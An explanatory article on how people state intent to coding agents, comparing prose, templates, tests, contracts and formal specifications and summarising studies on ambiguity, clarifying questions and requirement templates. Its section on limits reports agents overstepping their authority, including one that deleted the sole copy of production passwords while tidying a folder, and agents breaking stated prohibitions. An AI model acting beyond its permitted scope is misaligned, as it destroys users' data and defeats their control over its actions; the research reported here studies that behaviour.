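# How to State What You Want to a Coding Agent: Prose, Schemas, Tests, Contracts and Formal Specifications

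## What it means to state intent to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A person types a request, and minutes or hours later the agent returns changed files. The request can be a sentence, a filled-in template, a set of tests, conditions written into the code, or a statement in a mathematical language with a proof that the code meets it. These formats differ in how much work they take and which mistakes they catch.

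### What the agent does with a request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. Software around the model places the user's request at the end of a longer prompt, after the tool definitions, the permission rules, any standing instructions and a note on the working directory. The model then outputs either a reply or a tool call, such as one that lists a folder or runs a test. The software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls until the model produces a message for the user, which may be a follow-up question or a report that the work is done.

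Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a likely sequence of steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. This request defines when the work is done, because the tests either pass or fail. Most requests include no such check. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent ordinarily stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

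A programmer told to remove duplicates from a customer list would ask which record to keep, or would remember the answer from last time. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that a human developer settles such points through domain knowledge and conversation, while a language model settles them by matching patterns in its training data. The wording of the request therefore has to convey details that a programmer used to work out. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) calls the prompt "functionally a software requirement".

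Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, give this an exact form. Let Y be the program the person has in mind, U the description they write, and Ŷ the program they get back. If the description is the only route from Y to Ŷ, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The finished program can't reflect more of this person's wishes than the description carried. The model may still guess well, because many people want the same thing, but then it is guessing about people in general. Real agents also have a route that the inequality leaves out. They read the repository (the project's files and their history), and existing code, tests and instruction files often hold traces of what the person wants.

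Anthropic's documentation tells users that they don't need perfect prompts and can interrupt, correct and refine as the agent works. This restores some of the lost conversation, but only for misreadings the user notices. According to Lahiri, users will notice fewer of them because agents write code faster than people can review it, and because even wrong code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests. In "vibe coding", where people accept the result with little or no review, what the person wrote down beforehand is almost the only thing that can catch a misreading.

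### One request, four programs

Lahiri illustrates the problem with a request of seven words: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". It has at least four reasonable readings. On the list [1,2,3,2,4] they give:

- **Keep-first**, which keeps the first copy of each number: [1,2,3,4]
- **Keep-last**, which keeps the last copy of each number: [1,3,2,4]
- **Sorted-set**, which returns each distinct number once, in ascending order: [1,2,3,4]
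- **Drop-repeats**, which drops every number that occurs more than once: [1,3,4]

All four are in everyday use. The Python data library pandas has a single function for dropping duplicates, with a setting that selects keep-first, keep-last or drop-repeats. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, the function for finding unique elements returns them sorted. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) took the example from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, where the programmer wanted drop-repeats, which gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri's typical model answer, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, is keep-first.

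Keep-first and sorted-set both return [1,2,3,4] on this list, so a user who sees that output can't tell which of the two programs they have. If the first and last numbers are swapped, all four programs give different outputs. On [4,2,3,2,1], keep-first gives [4,2,3,1], keep-last gives [4,3,2,1], sorted-set gives [1,2,3,4], and drop-repeats gives [4,3,1].

A longer sentence helps less than one might expect. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a version in which duplicate occurrences must be removed while "preserving the initial order of the remaining elements". The extra phrase rules out sorted-set. They point out that keep-first and drop-repeats both still fit it, and so does keep-last. Another exercise, reproduced in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), is to write a function that removes all duplicates and returns the result in ascending order. The formal specification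 attached to the exercise defines this as sorted-set, but someone with drop-repeats in mind could read the same English sentence and return [1,3,4], which is also in ascending order.

### Intent, specification and the gap between them

**Intent** is what the person wants the program to do, including what they would say only if asked. Wagner and colleagues model it as the set of programs that satisfy every constraint the person stated or left implicit. *BeSpec* (2026) similarly distinguishes "written intent", which is what the description literally states, from "true intent", which is what the task requires.

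People leave constraints implicit for different reasons. They may have a definite result in mind and assume they don't need to say so. Or they may let the agent choose within limits, as Anthropic's documentation encourages when it advises users to trust Claude with the details. Wagner and colleagues also describe latent preferences, which people discover only when they see a result and dislike it. These are a problem for every format, because people can't write down preferences they don't yet know they have. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "intent" more broadly, to cover the reasons behind a decision as well as its content.

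A **specification** is any written statement of what the program must do, in any format. *What is a "Specification"?* (Computer Things newsletter, 2021) gives a practical criterion, which is that people can use the statements in a specification to judge whether a system is correct. A single test qualifies, though it may leave much of the program's behavior unspecified. For example, the test that `Max([1, 3, 2])` equals 3 also passes for a function that returns the largest absolute value.

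In everyday use, "spec" has a much looser meaning. For *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) tried three tools for spec-driven development, which means writing a specification file first and having the agent implement from it. She found no general definition of "spec". Her own attempt at one describes a structured, natural-language document about the software's behaviour, but she had heard people use the word for just a detailed prompt. Lahiri is interested in specifications that a machine can check, and he classes the natural-language documents produced by one such tool, GitHub's Spec Kit, as informal and uncheckable. So two teams that both report that they "wrote a spec first" may have done quite different things.

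The **intent gap** is the difference between what the person meant and what the program does. It can arise because the agent misreads the request and correctly builds the wrong thing, such as a keep-first function for someone who wanted drop-repeats, or because it reads the request correctly but writes a bug. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats misreading separately. It describes the agent as forming an internal specification from the request, and defines "task alignment" as the similarity between that specification and the user's own. Distinguishing misreadings from bugs matters because the usual remedies for bugs don't fix misreadings. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably base them on the same misreading, so the keep-first function will pass.

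**Ambiguity** means that a reader can take a statement in more than one way. Much of it is harmless, so Yang and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible readings, describing functions F₁ and F₂, and F₁(x) ≠ F₂(x) for some input x. Keep-first and sorted-set count as different readings because they give different results for lists like [4,2,3,2,1], even though they agree on [1,2,3,2,4].

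**Underspecification** means that a statement leaves open a decision that the agent then has to make. Researchers distinguish it from ambiguity in different ways. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language, while underspecification arises when a request and its context together don't settle what the agent should do. On that view, the same request may be underspecified in one project and clear in another, where an instruction file states that all lists stay in their original order. Yang and colleagues instead count missing details as a kind of ambiguity, which they call vagueness.

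The duplicates request is ambiguous and also leaves decisions open. "Duplicates" could mean the surplus copies or every number that has a copy. Even if the person clarifies that they want to keep one copy of each number, the request doesn't specify which copy to keep, whether to sort the result, or whether to alter the original list or return a new one, which pandas controls with a separate option. These decisions are missing from the request, so no word in it could be misread on them. Rewording can fix an ambiguity, but someone has to notice an open decision before they can add what is missing.

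Some decisions can stay open. Wagner and colleagues separate cases where the speaker has a preference, perhaps unspoken, from cases where any choice will do. Someone who only wants to count the distinct numbers in a list can accept keep-first, keep-last or sorted-set, since all three return lists of the same length, but drop-repeats would give them the wrong count.

### The range of formats

Writing down every detail takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. Wagner and colleagues argue that prose is shorter than a formal specification when a task leaves a lot of freedom, because the writer can skip whatever doesn't matter. A formal language makes the writer state every detail, even those the task doesn't need. As the requirements tighten, the prose grows, and past some threshold the formal version is shorter. Wagner and colleagues compare only length, not the time someone needs to learn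 a formal notation or read it back, so the point at which the formal version takes less effort in practice may lie elsewhere.

The table shows the main formats, each stating the drop-repeats reading.

| Format | The duplicates request in that format | Who or what can check the program against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | "Drop every number that occurs more than once." | A person, by reading and trying things out |
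| Structured format (template, YAML, JSON) | `repeated_numbers: drop_all` | A parser checks the form of the file; a person checks the program |
| Tests | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | A test runner, on the listed inputs |
| Contracts in the code | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | The running program, on each call |
| Formal specification | For every list, a number is in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input | A verifier, for all allowed inputs |

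The last three rows follow Lahiri's spectrum of checkable specifications. He distinguishes specifying what the code should do from verifying whether it does. Tests and contracts require running the program, so they reveal an error only when an input triggers it. A formal specification in a language such as Dafny or Verus allows a proof that the code meets it before the program runs. He places domain-specific languages beyond these. They are small notations for one kind of problem, complete enough for a tool to generate correct code directly. He regards the levels as complementary. For example, a test can expose a mistake in a contract.

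### Four questions for every format

A format can reduce how often agents misread a request by forcing the writer to make a choice explicit, as the pandas setting does. But the field `remove_duplicates: true` is as ambiguous as the English phrase "remove duplicates".

Formal-looking statements leave things open too. Lahiri's contract for drop-repeats, a function for removing duplicates, requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs once in the input be in the result. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the output [1,1,3,4] meets both conditions even though it repeats the 1. A specification that accepts wrong behaviour in this way is too weak, and one that rejects right behaviour is too strong.

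The table outlines what a machine can check about a program. It doesn't cover the specification itself because, as Lahiri notes, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. A verifier can soundly prove that a program implements keep-first for every possible list, even if the user wanted drop-repeats.

Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the agreement between a person's judgement of the agent's output and the truth about it, so it depends on the reader as well as the format. Most programmers can understand a two-line test at a glance, but far fewer can read a page of Dafny. People who review the code later also need to know why it behaves as it does. Storey observes that teams capture intent best when they make a decision, and that recovering it afterwards can be difficult or impossible. For example, a maintainer can see from a single test that a function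 deletes every repeated number, but can't tell whether somebody wanted that or an agent misread a request a year ago unless somebody recorded the intent.

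## Plain prose and the gaps agents fill

Most people give a coding agent its work in ordinary sentences. Anyone who can describe a job to a colleague can write them, and the writer can include the job's purpose and their priorities as well as the task. Suppose a shop owner writes, "Remove duplicates from the mailing list, because some customers get the newsletter twice." The reason rules out drop-repeats, which would remove those customers from the list entirely. If the owner adds that new entries go at the end of the list and that a current address matters more than an old one, keep-last becomes the sensible choice.

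Prose also lets the writer leave gaps without noticing. A request may use ambiguous words, leave decisions open, or fail to mention what the agent must not change. Agents usually fill these gaps by guessing and carry on.

### Vague words and missing details

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how much these gaps lower success rates on short programming exercises. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, altered each exercise by deleting its goal, deleting a technical condition such as the sort order, or replacing a precise term with a vague one like "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the exercises when it had the missing information and 8.94% when it didn't. Much of that drop follows from the study's design, since reviewers checked that nobody could solve the altered versions without making assumptions.

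The comparison between kinds of gap is more informative. GPT-4o solved 10.37% of the exercises that lacked a condition, 9.76% of those that lacked a goal and 6.71% of those with a vague term. These differences are small, but the order has a plausible explanation. According to the researchers, agents readily detect missing information but struggle to recognise that a word is vague. For example, "Clean up the list" reads like a complete instruction, even though "clean up" could mean several things.

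### Whether agents notice, and what answers are worth

In a real project the agent can look for missing details in the code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 Python projects, with tests that check each fix. Human annotators had already judged that these issues contained enough detail. GPT-4o then wrote a short summary of each one, under instructions to leave out whatever an agent would need to solve it. One summary mentioned only that "a method" failed on byte input, so the agent had to ask which method it was (`Header.fromstring`).

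Each model worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the summary and no chance to ask questions, and with the summary and a simulated user it could question. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and the locations of the files to change. It answered only from those, and if they didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

The study's headline gain of "up to 74%" from interaction is relative to the score on the same vague summaries without questions. At that rate, a model that solved 20 issues in 100 without asking would solve about 35 with the answers. Even with questions, the models scored lower than they did on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, the two Claude 3.5 models up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

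The prompt in this test told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask, so the test measures how much the answers helped, but not whether an agent would have asked on its own. In a second test, each agent received either the full issue or the summary at random and could choose whether to ask. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. When it invited questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summaries. When it stressed that success depended on having every detail, Claude asked nothing on 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 3% of the full issues. Other models barely responded to the wording or responded badly. Qwen 3 Coder, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, never asked under any prompt. Under the stronger prompts, Llama asked on more than 90% of the issues, whether they were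 vague or complete.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The summaries also left out more detail than most naturally vague issues, which tend to keep error messages and code snippets, so asking probably helps less on ordinary requests. Still, a user who wants questions is better off requesting them, because an agent may ask nothing even when the request is unclear.

### Which questions are worth asking

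Every question takes up the user's time, and some missing facts matter more than others. In a follow-up, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) read annotators' notes on 112 badly underspecified issues and sorted the missing facts into six kinds. They then used GPT-5 to remove one to three of these kinds from issues in SWE-bench Verified, and had an agent attempt 700 of the edited issues without asking questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full issues.

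The researchers estimated how much each kind of fact contributed by training a model to predict success from the facts that were present and then computing Shapley values. A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it shifts the prediction across different combinations of the other facts.

| Kind of fact | Example | Share of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or a trace of where the program crashed | 34.0% |
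| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% |
| External references | What a linked page contains | 6.5% |

The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. It also comes from tasks in existing projects, many of them bug fixes, where an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty line and the agent can often infer the right behaviour from the surrounding code. Someone who wants a new program has no error message, and stating the expected behaviour probably matters much more in that case.

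A question about an important fact is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy, look up or run, such as a stack trace or the Python version. "What is the middleware execution order?" was not answerable, because someone who reports a bug rarely knows the program's internals.

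They used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that does nothing but write clarifying questions. Its training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the issue, answerable and aimed at the costlier kinds of fact. A separate agent then attempted 250 vague issues with the answers in hand:

| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
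| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more issues out of 250 than GPT-5, so its main benefit is that the user has two fewer questions to answer. Rewarding answerable questions during training was essential, since without that reward the agent solved 24.4% of the issues, hardly more than when it asked no questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

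*CONTRA* (2026) generates programs under alternative answers to a question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. For the duplicates request, it would keep "Which copy should stay?" because keeping the first copy and keeping the last return different lists. It would drop a question about whether to use a loop or a dictionary. This applies Yang and colleagues' criterion for ambiguity to questions. TiCoder goes further and shows the user a test to accept or reject.

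People can also reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask by supplying the details that agents most often overlook. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares agents' work with a checklist of points they should have settled before coding. Agents captured the aim and scope of a task most reliably and did worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data. Codex, averaged over six models, covered 42.0% of the points on code structure and 41.9% of those on data. For example, a user may think it too obvious to mention whether an empty field means "zero" or "unknown".

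### When the whole program is missing

An agent that starts a new program has little or no existing code to consult, so the request has to include more information. For *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed requirements document for each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The documents averaged about 6,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the researchers then reduced each one to a vague request of about 280 tokens. Agents could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions before and during the work.

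The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements, 73.7% against 69.6%, but passed slightly fewer tests. In a further trial on 50 smaller projects, agents received all the available answers along with the vague request, so they had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse with this list than with the original document. Scattered answers seem harder to use than a coherent description, so it may help to have the agent rewrite the request to include the answers, and to check that version before coding starts.

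Models from late 2026 do better, though the pattern is similar. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every hidden test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

For two cheaper models, the researchers also varied what the agent knew and when it could ask:

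| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding closed a little over half of the gap between the vague request and the complete requirements. Part of the remaining gap arose because the agents stopped asking too early. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but on average they stopped when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was used.

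Surprisingly, questions during coding helped less, even though an agent often discovers a problem only once it starts work. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. The researchers tried this only with the two cheapest models, and stronger ones may cope better. For now, the result favours asking questions at the start over making repeated corrections later.

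All these studies used simulated users, who know their requirements in full and never change their minds. Real people have latent preferences that no early question can draw out. But a real client might also volunteer an important detail that the agent never asked about, while the simulated clients in *SWE-Clar* had instructions not to.

### Limits the request never mentions

A request describes what should change and usually takes for granted that everything else should stay as it is. Agents sometimes finish the task but also do things nobody wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test of the stated task would have passed because the rubbish was gone.

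The researchers built harmless tasks like this one and recorded whether the agent exceeded its authority by changing anything or reading sensitive files. In a first set of 76 scenarios, they ran Claude Code with and without text that stated the permitted scope. Removing that text raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

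A sentence about limits had a much weaker effect in a broader test that also varied the style of the prompt, the files in the folder and other features. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The earlier figures were also unstable. In one repeat with another model, the rate without the scope text was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that is more inclined to stop and ask. To protect a folder of passwords, it is therefore safer to restrict the agent's access to it and use the written warning only as an additional safeguard.

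*SNARE* (2026) puts the rate at 19.51% across four agents and five models. Its scenarios were designed to provoke such behaviour, so this figure is not an estimate for everyday work. The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission they did not have.

Agents also break limits the user has stated. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a benchmark called ANCHOR, which gives agents explicit constraints, such as which files to modify and which checks to run. The best system obeyed 70.1% of the individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks met all their constraints.

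In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each task lists the files that the agent may change, and a second agent compares the project folder before and after each block of tasks. The agents that did the work made only one undeclared change in that folder. The agent in charge of the checks had instructions to stop whenever it found an undeclared change, but it did so in only four of 11 cases. Abdo and Brom studied nine features from their own projects without a comparison group, so they can't show how much the file lists helped.

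### Dijkstra's objection and a 926-word specification

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) thought that programming in ordinary language was a mistake in principle. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that communication between person and machine is itself work, so changing the interface can leave both with more to do instead of just shifting work from one to the other. He was answering people who blamed formal notation for the difficulty of programming and hoped that a cleverer machine would take over some of the burden.

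His main argument was that formal texts have to obey a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that writers find almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that the "naturalness" of people's native tongue comes down to how easily they can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". As an example, he argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, while the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole later allowed schoolchildren to do what had once required genius.

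Dijkstra offered an argument and a reading of history but no experiment. He expected natural language programming to fail, yet agents now build working software from prose every day. But his point about the writer holds up well. He credited high-level programming languages with turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers, and prose gives the writer no such warning. In the Upwork tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote programs from 100 incomplete requests that it had no way to clarify, and 94 of the programs failed.

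In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. He had a language model write a 926-word prose specification for a coding agent. The specification covered the program's commands and settings, its handling of conversations, tools and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. Given this specification and the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", Claude Code produced a working agent that needed no manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote another working version of itself. He checked both programs against the specification by hand.

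He concludes that engineers should maintain and review the specification rather than the code, because an agent can regenerate the code at any time. An engineer can read 926 words in under five minutes, which is an advantage of prose over a long program or a page of logic.

The experiment shows that a short prose description can be enough to produce a working program. It can't show that prose conveys what a particular person wants, because Monperrus compared the programs with the text, not with anyone's unstated wishes. Rebuilding the agent a second time adds less evidence than it may appear to, because the new agent also relies on a language model to interpret the specification. There were no hidden tests, and Monperrus describes the specification as simple. He also found that older and smaller models failed the task.

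A coding agent is a familiar kind of program, too. OpenHands and others are open source, so the model has probably seen many examples in training, and the basic loop is short. If the specification omits a detail, the conventional choice will probably be acceptable. The shop owner's mailing list is different, because a model can't learn from its training data which of two addresses this owner trusts. A language model also wrote the specification, and it may have left out just the details another model would assume.

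Familiarity probably explains why so few words were enough, but not the whole result, because prose can also work for less standard programs if it is complete. With full requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 75% of the Upwork tasks, many of which depended on a client's own rules. Monperrus didn't test the role of familiarity. A test could add a few unusual rules to the specification, remove them one at a time, and measure how often the agent falls back on convention.

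Monperrus suggests finding gaps in a specification by giving it to two engineers or two language models and comparing how the resulting programs behave. Any difference reveals an ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is unambiguous, especially between models that learned from similar code. Two models asked to remove duplicates may both implement keep-first, and a person who wanted drop-repeats would see no sign of a problem.

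## Which requirements to write down

Prose easily leaves gaps, so the writer has to decide which ones to close before choosing a format. Polishing the wording does little by itself. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 detailed bug reports and feature requests in the casual style that developers use with agents, keeping all the information. Across four models, the average success rate stayed the same on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 percentage points on feature requests, a drop that could easily be chance. Removing certain kinds of information lowered the success rate much more.

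### Seven kinds of requirement

Suppose someone wants keep-last for a list of whole numbers. They could write down seven kinds of requirement:

| Kind | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | What the program must do | "Remove duplicates from the list." |
| Constraint | A limit on which solutions are acceptable | "Process a million numbers in under two seconds." |
| Invariant | A property that must hold on every run | "Every number in the input occurs exactly once in the result." |
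| Prohibited behaviour | What the program must never do | "Do not alter the original list." |
| Edge case | What to do with an unusual input | "If the list is empty, return an empty list." |
| Tie-breaking rule | Which of several valid results to choose | "Keep the last copy of each number where it stands." |
| Acceptance criterion | A condition for accepting the work | "Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function returns [1,3,2,4]." |

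The functional requirement fits all four readings of the request. The invariant rules out drop-repeats, and the tie-breaking rule then selects keep-last. The acceptance criterion also excludes the three wrong readings, but it covers only one list. The other three lines settle questions about speed, side effects and empty lists that the agent would otherwise decide, but they don't help to choose a reading.

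The kinds of requirement overlap. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terms* (Wiegers and Beatty, 2013) defines acceptance criteria as conditions a product must satisfy for a user, customer or other stakeholder to accept it, so any other line in the table could serve as one. The label a requirement gets matters little. The table is mainly useful as a set of prompts, because questions such as "What must never happen?" bring up decisions the writer hadn't noticed.

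### What happens when a kind is missing

Some omissions are much easier to spot than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions and reporting on access logs. It removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (here, rules about what the agent could do and which data it could read). Five models, each in four agent programs, attempted every version.

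| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't told the goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice, but agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as before and broke the rules almost every time. A user who only checks whether the work is finished will miss this kind of error. The 0.0% is not an estimate for everyday work, because the tasks included tools that broke rules the agents had to obey but hadn't been told.

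The agents seldom asked about missing constraints, either. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. They advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs.

Constraints on the program itself are also easy to overlook. *DevIntent* (2026) covers 49 algorithm problems in which developers would take some constraints for granted. Even when the code passed the stated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated such constraints in about 54.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 63.5%.

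Kim and colleagues found that the most valuable addition to a bug report is a statement of the desired behaviour. Removing it lowered success by 8.0 points on average, while removing the reproduction steps, environment details and other extras together lowered it by only 1.8. For feature requests, which already describe the desired behaviour, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature. Including it raised success by 3.4 points on average, though much of that gain came from one model. Only about 5% of the real requests they examined included the desired behaviour for a bug fix or the reason for a feature.

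This partly conflicts with the estimates by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who ranked expected behaviour below reproduction steps and software versions. Both results are consistent with a clear account of the failure mattering most, since Kim and colleagues kept that in every version, but they differ on what to add next. Kim's team ran the same tasks with and without each field, which measures a field's contribution more directly than estimating it from a mixture of edited issues. They didn't test the strongest models available, but one sentence on the desired behaviour takes little effort, so it is worth including anyway.

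Agents may not follow a prohibition even when the user states it. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models obeyed constraints that matched their usual way of writing code more than 99% of the time, and other constraints much less often. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulated debugging sessions with three rules that required something and five that forbade something. As the sessions grew longer, models increasingly broke the prohibitions but kept following the requirements, and the difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed data. Models continued to start their replies with a required status label, so a user could easily assume they were still following the other rules.

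"Return a new list" is therefore probably safer than "do not alter the original list", though neither study tested that kind of rewording.

### An experiment with 72 people

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) asked 72 people to write their own specifications, whereas the previous studies edited existing requests. All the participants had taken a course in requirements engineering within the previous five years. Half wrote a Python function that suggests meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether limited resources can meet a set of requests. The task descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, one said that meetings had to respect "typical working hours" without giving the hours.

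The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to each of three conditions, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models:

- **No specification:** participants could start prompting immediately.
- **Short template:** they first filled in the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- **Long template:** they first filled in the goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

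Everyone then used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write the code, wrote at least five tests of their own, and confirmed that the code passed them. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program and sorted the failures by type. The percentages in the table are the share of hidden tests of each type that failed.

| | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
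| Omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Violated invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Wrong tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mishandled edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% compared with no specification, and the long one reduced them by 47.2%. The largest improvement was in invariants, which apply to every run and so are easy to break in code that handles the obvious cases. But only one of the 72 programs passed every hidden test, and its author had used the long template.

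Participants then received a new requirement, such as not starting meetings after 15:00 on Fridays, and revised their programs. Eight revisions broke something that had worked before. Two of these were made without a specification, two with the short template and four with the long one. The four with the long template failed an average of about one test that had passed before, compared with about 4.5 for the two with the short template. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit rules make such regressions shallower, but the two programs without a specification also averaged only about one, and eight cases are too few to settle the question.

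The short template barely helped at first, but the group that used it improved considerably after revisions. Its average on a five-point scale of hidden-test results rose from 2.55 to 3.96, close to the long-template group's 4.13. The average for people without a specification rose only from 2.13 to 2.33. Updating the template may have led people to reconsider what they had left out.

### Confidence in the code

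Participants also predicted their programs' pass rates on the hidden tests. Before the change in requirements, people without a specification overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, and people with the short template overestimated it by about 6 points. People with the long template underestimated it by about 22 points.

Onagh and Nayebi describe this as improved calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and results. However, the error was just as large with the long template as with no specification, except that predictions were too low rather than too high. Most of the shift came from better code, since the actual result was 1.58 points higher on the five-point scale with the long template than without a specification, while the average prediction was 0.71 lower. Underestimating code is safer than overestimating it because it encourages people to check the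 code before they rely on it, but it can also waste their time.

### How much the experiment can show

The drop in failures is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker in one analysis than in the other. A simple comparison of the three groups gives p < 0.001, meaning that differences at least this large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments if the templates had no effect. In a second analysis, which accounts for the task, the long template cut expected failures to an estimated 48% of the level without a specification (p = 0.029). After correcting for multiple comparisons, that p-value rises to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

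But the second analysis has very wide margins, from 0.24 to 0.93. The figures from the simple comparison imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of only about five tests. A gap of ten tests between groups of 24 is large relative to that spread, and random assignment makes the simple comparison fair.

The choice of hidden tests is a more serious problem. The researchers based them partly on rules they considered plausible, so someone could specify reasonable working hours and still fail. The fields in the long template also closely match the types of failure, so the template in effect gave people a list of the kinds of rule the tests would check. In a real project, the writer usually knows the right working hours, which could make explicit rules more valuable than they were here. But a field for invariants is less useful for a program that has no important ones.

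The experiment also can't show which kind of requirement matters most. The odds of passing a hidden test were 2.80 times as high when a specification included functional requirements and 2.62 times as high when it included invariants or prohibited behaviour, but only 0.37 times as high when it included acceptance criteria. Onagh and Nayebi suggest this is because people wrote acceptance criteria more often in harder specifications.

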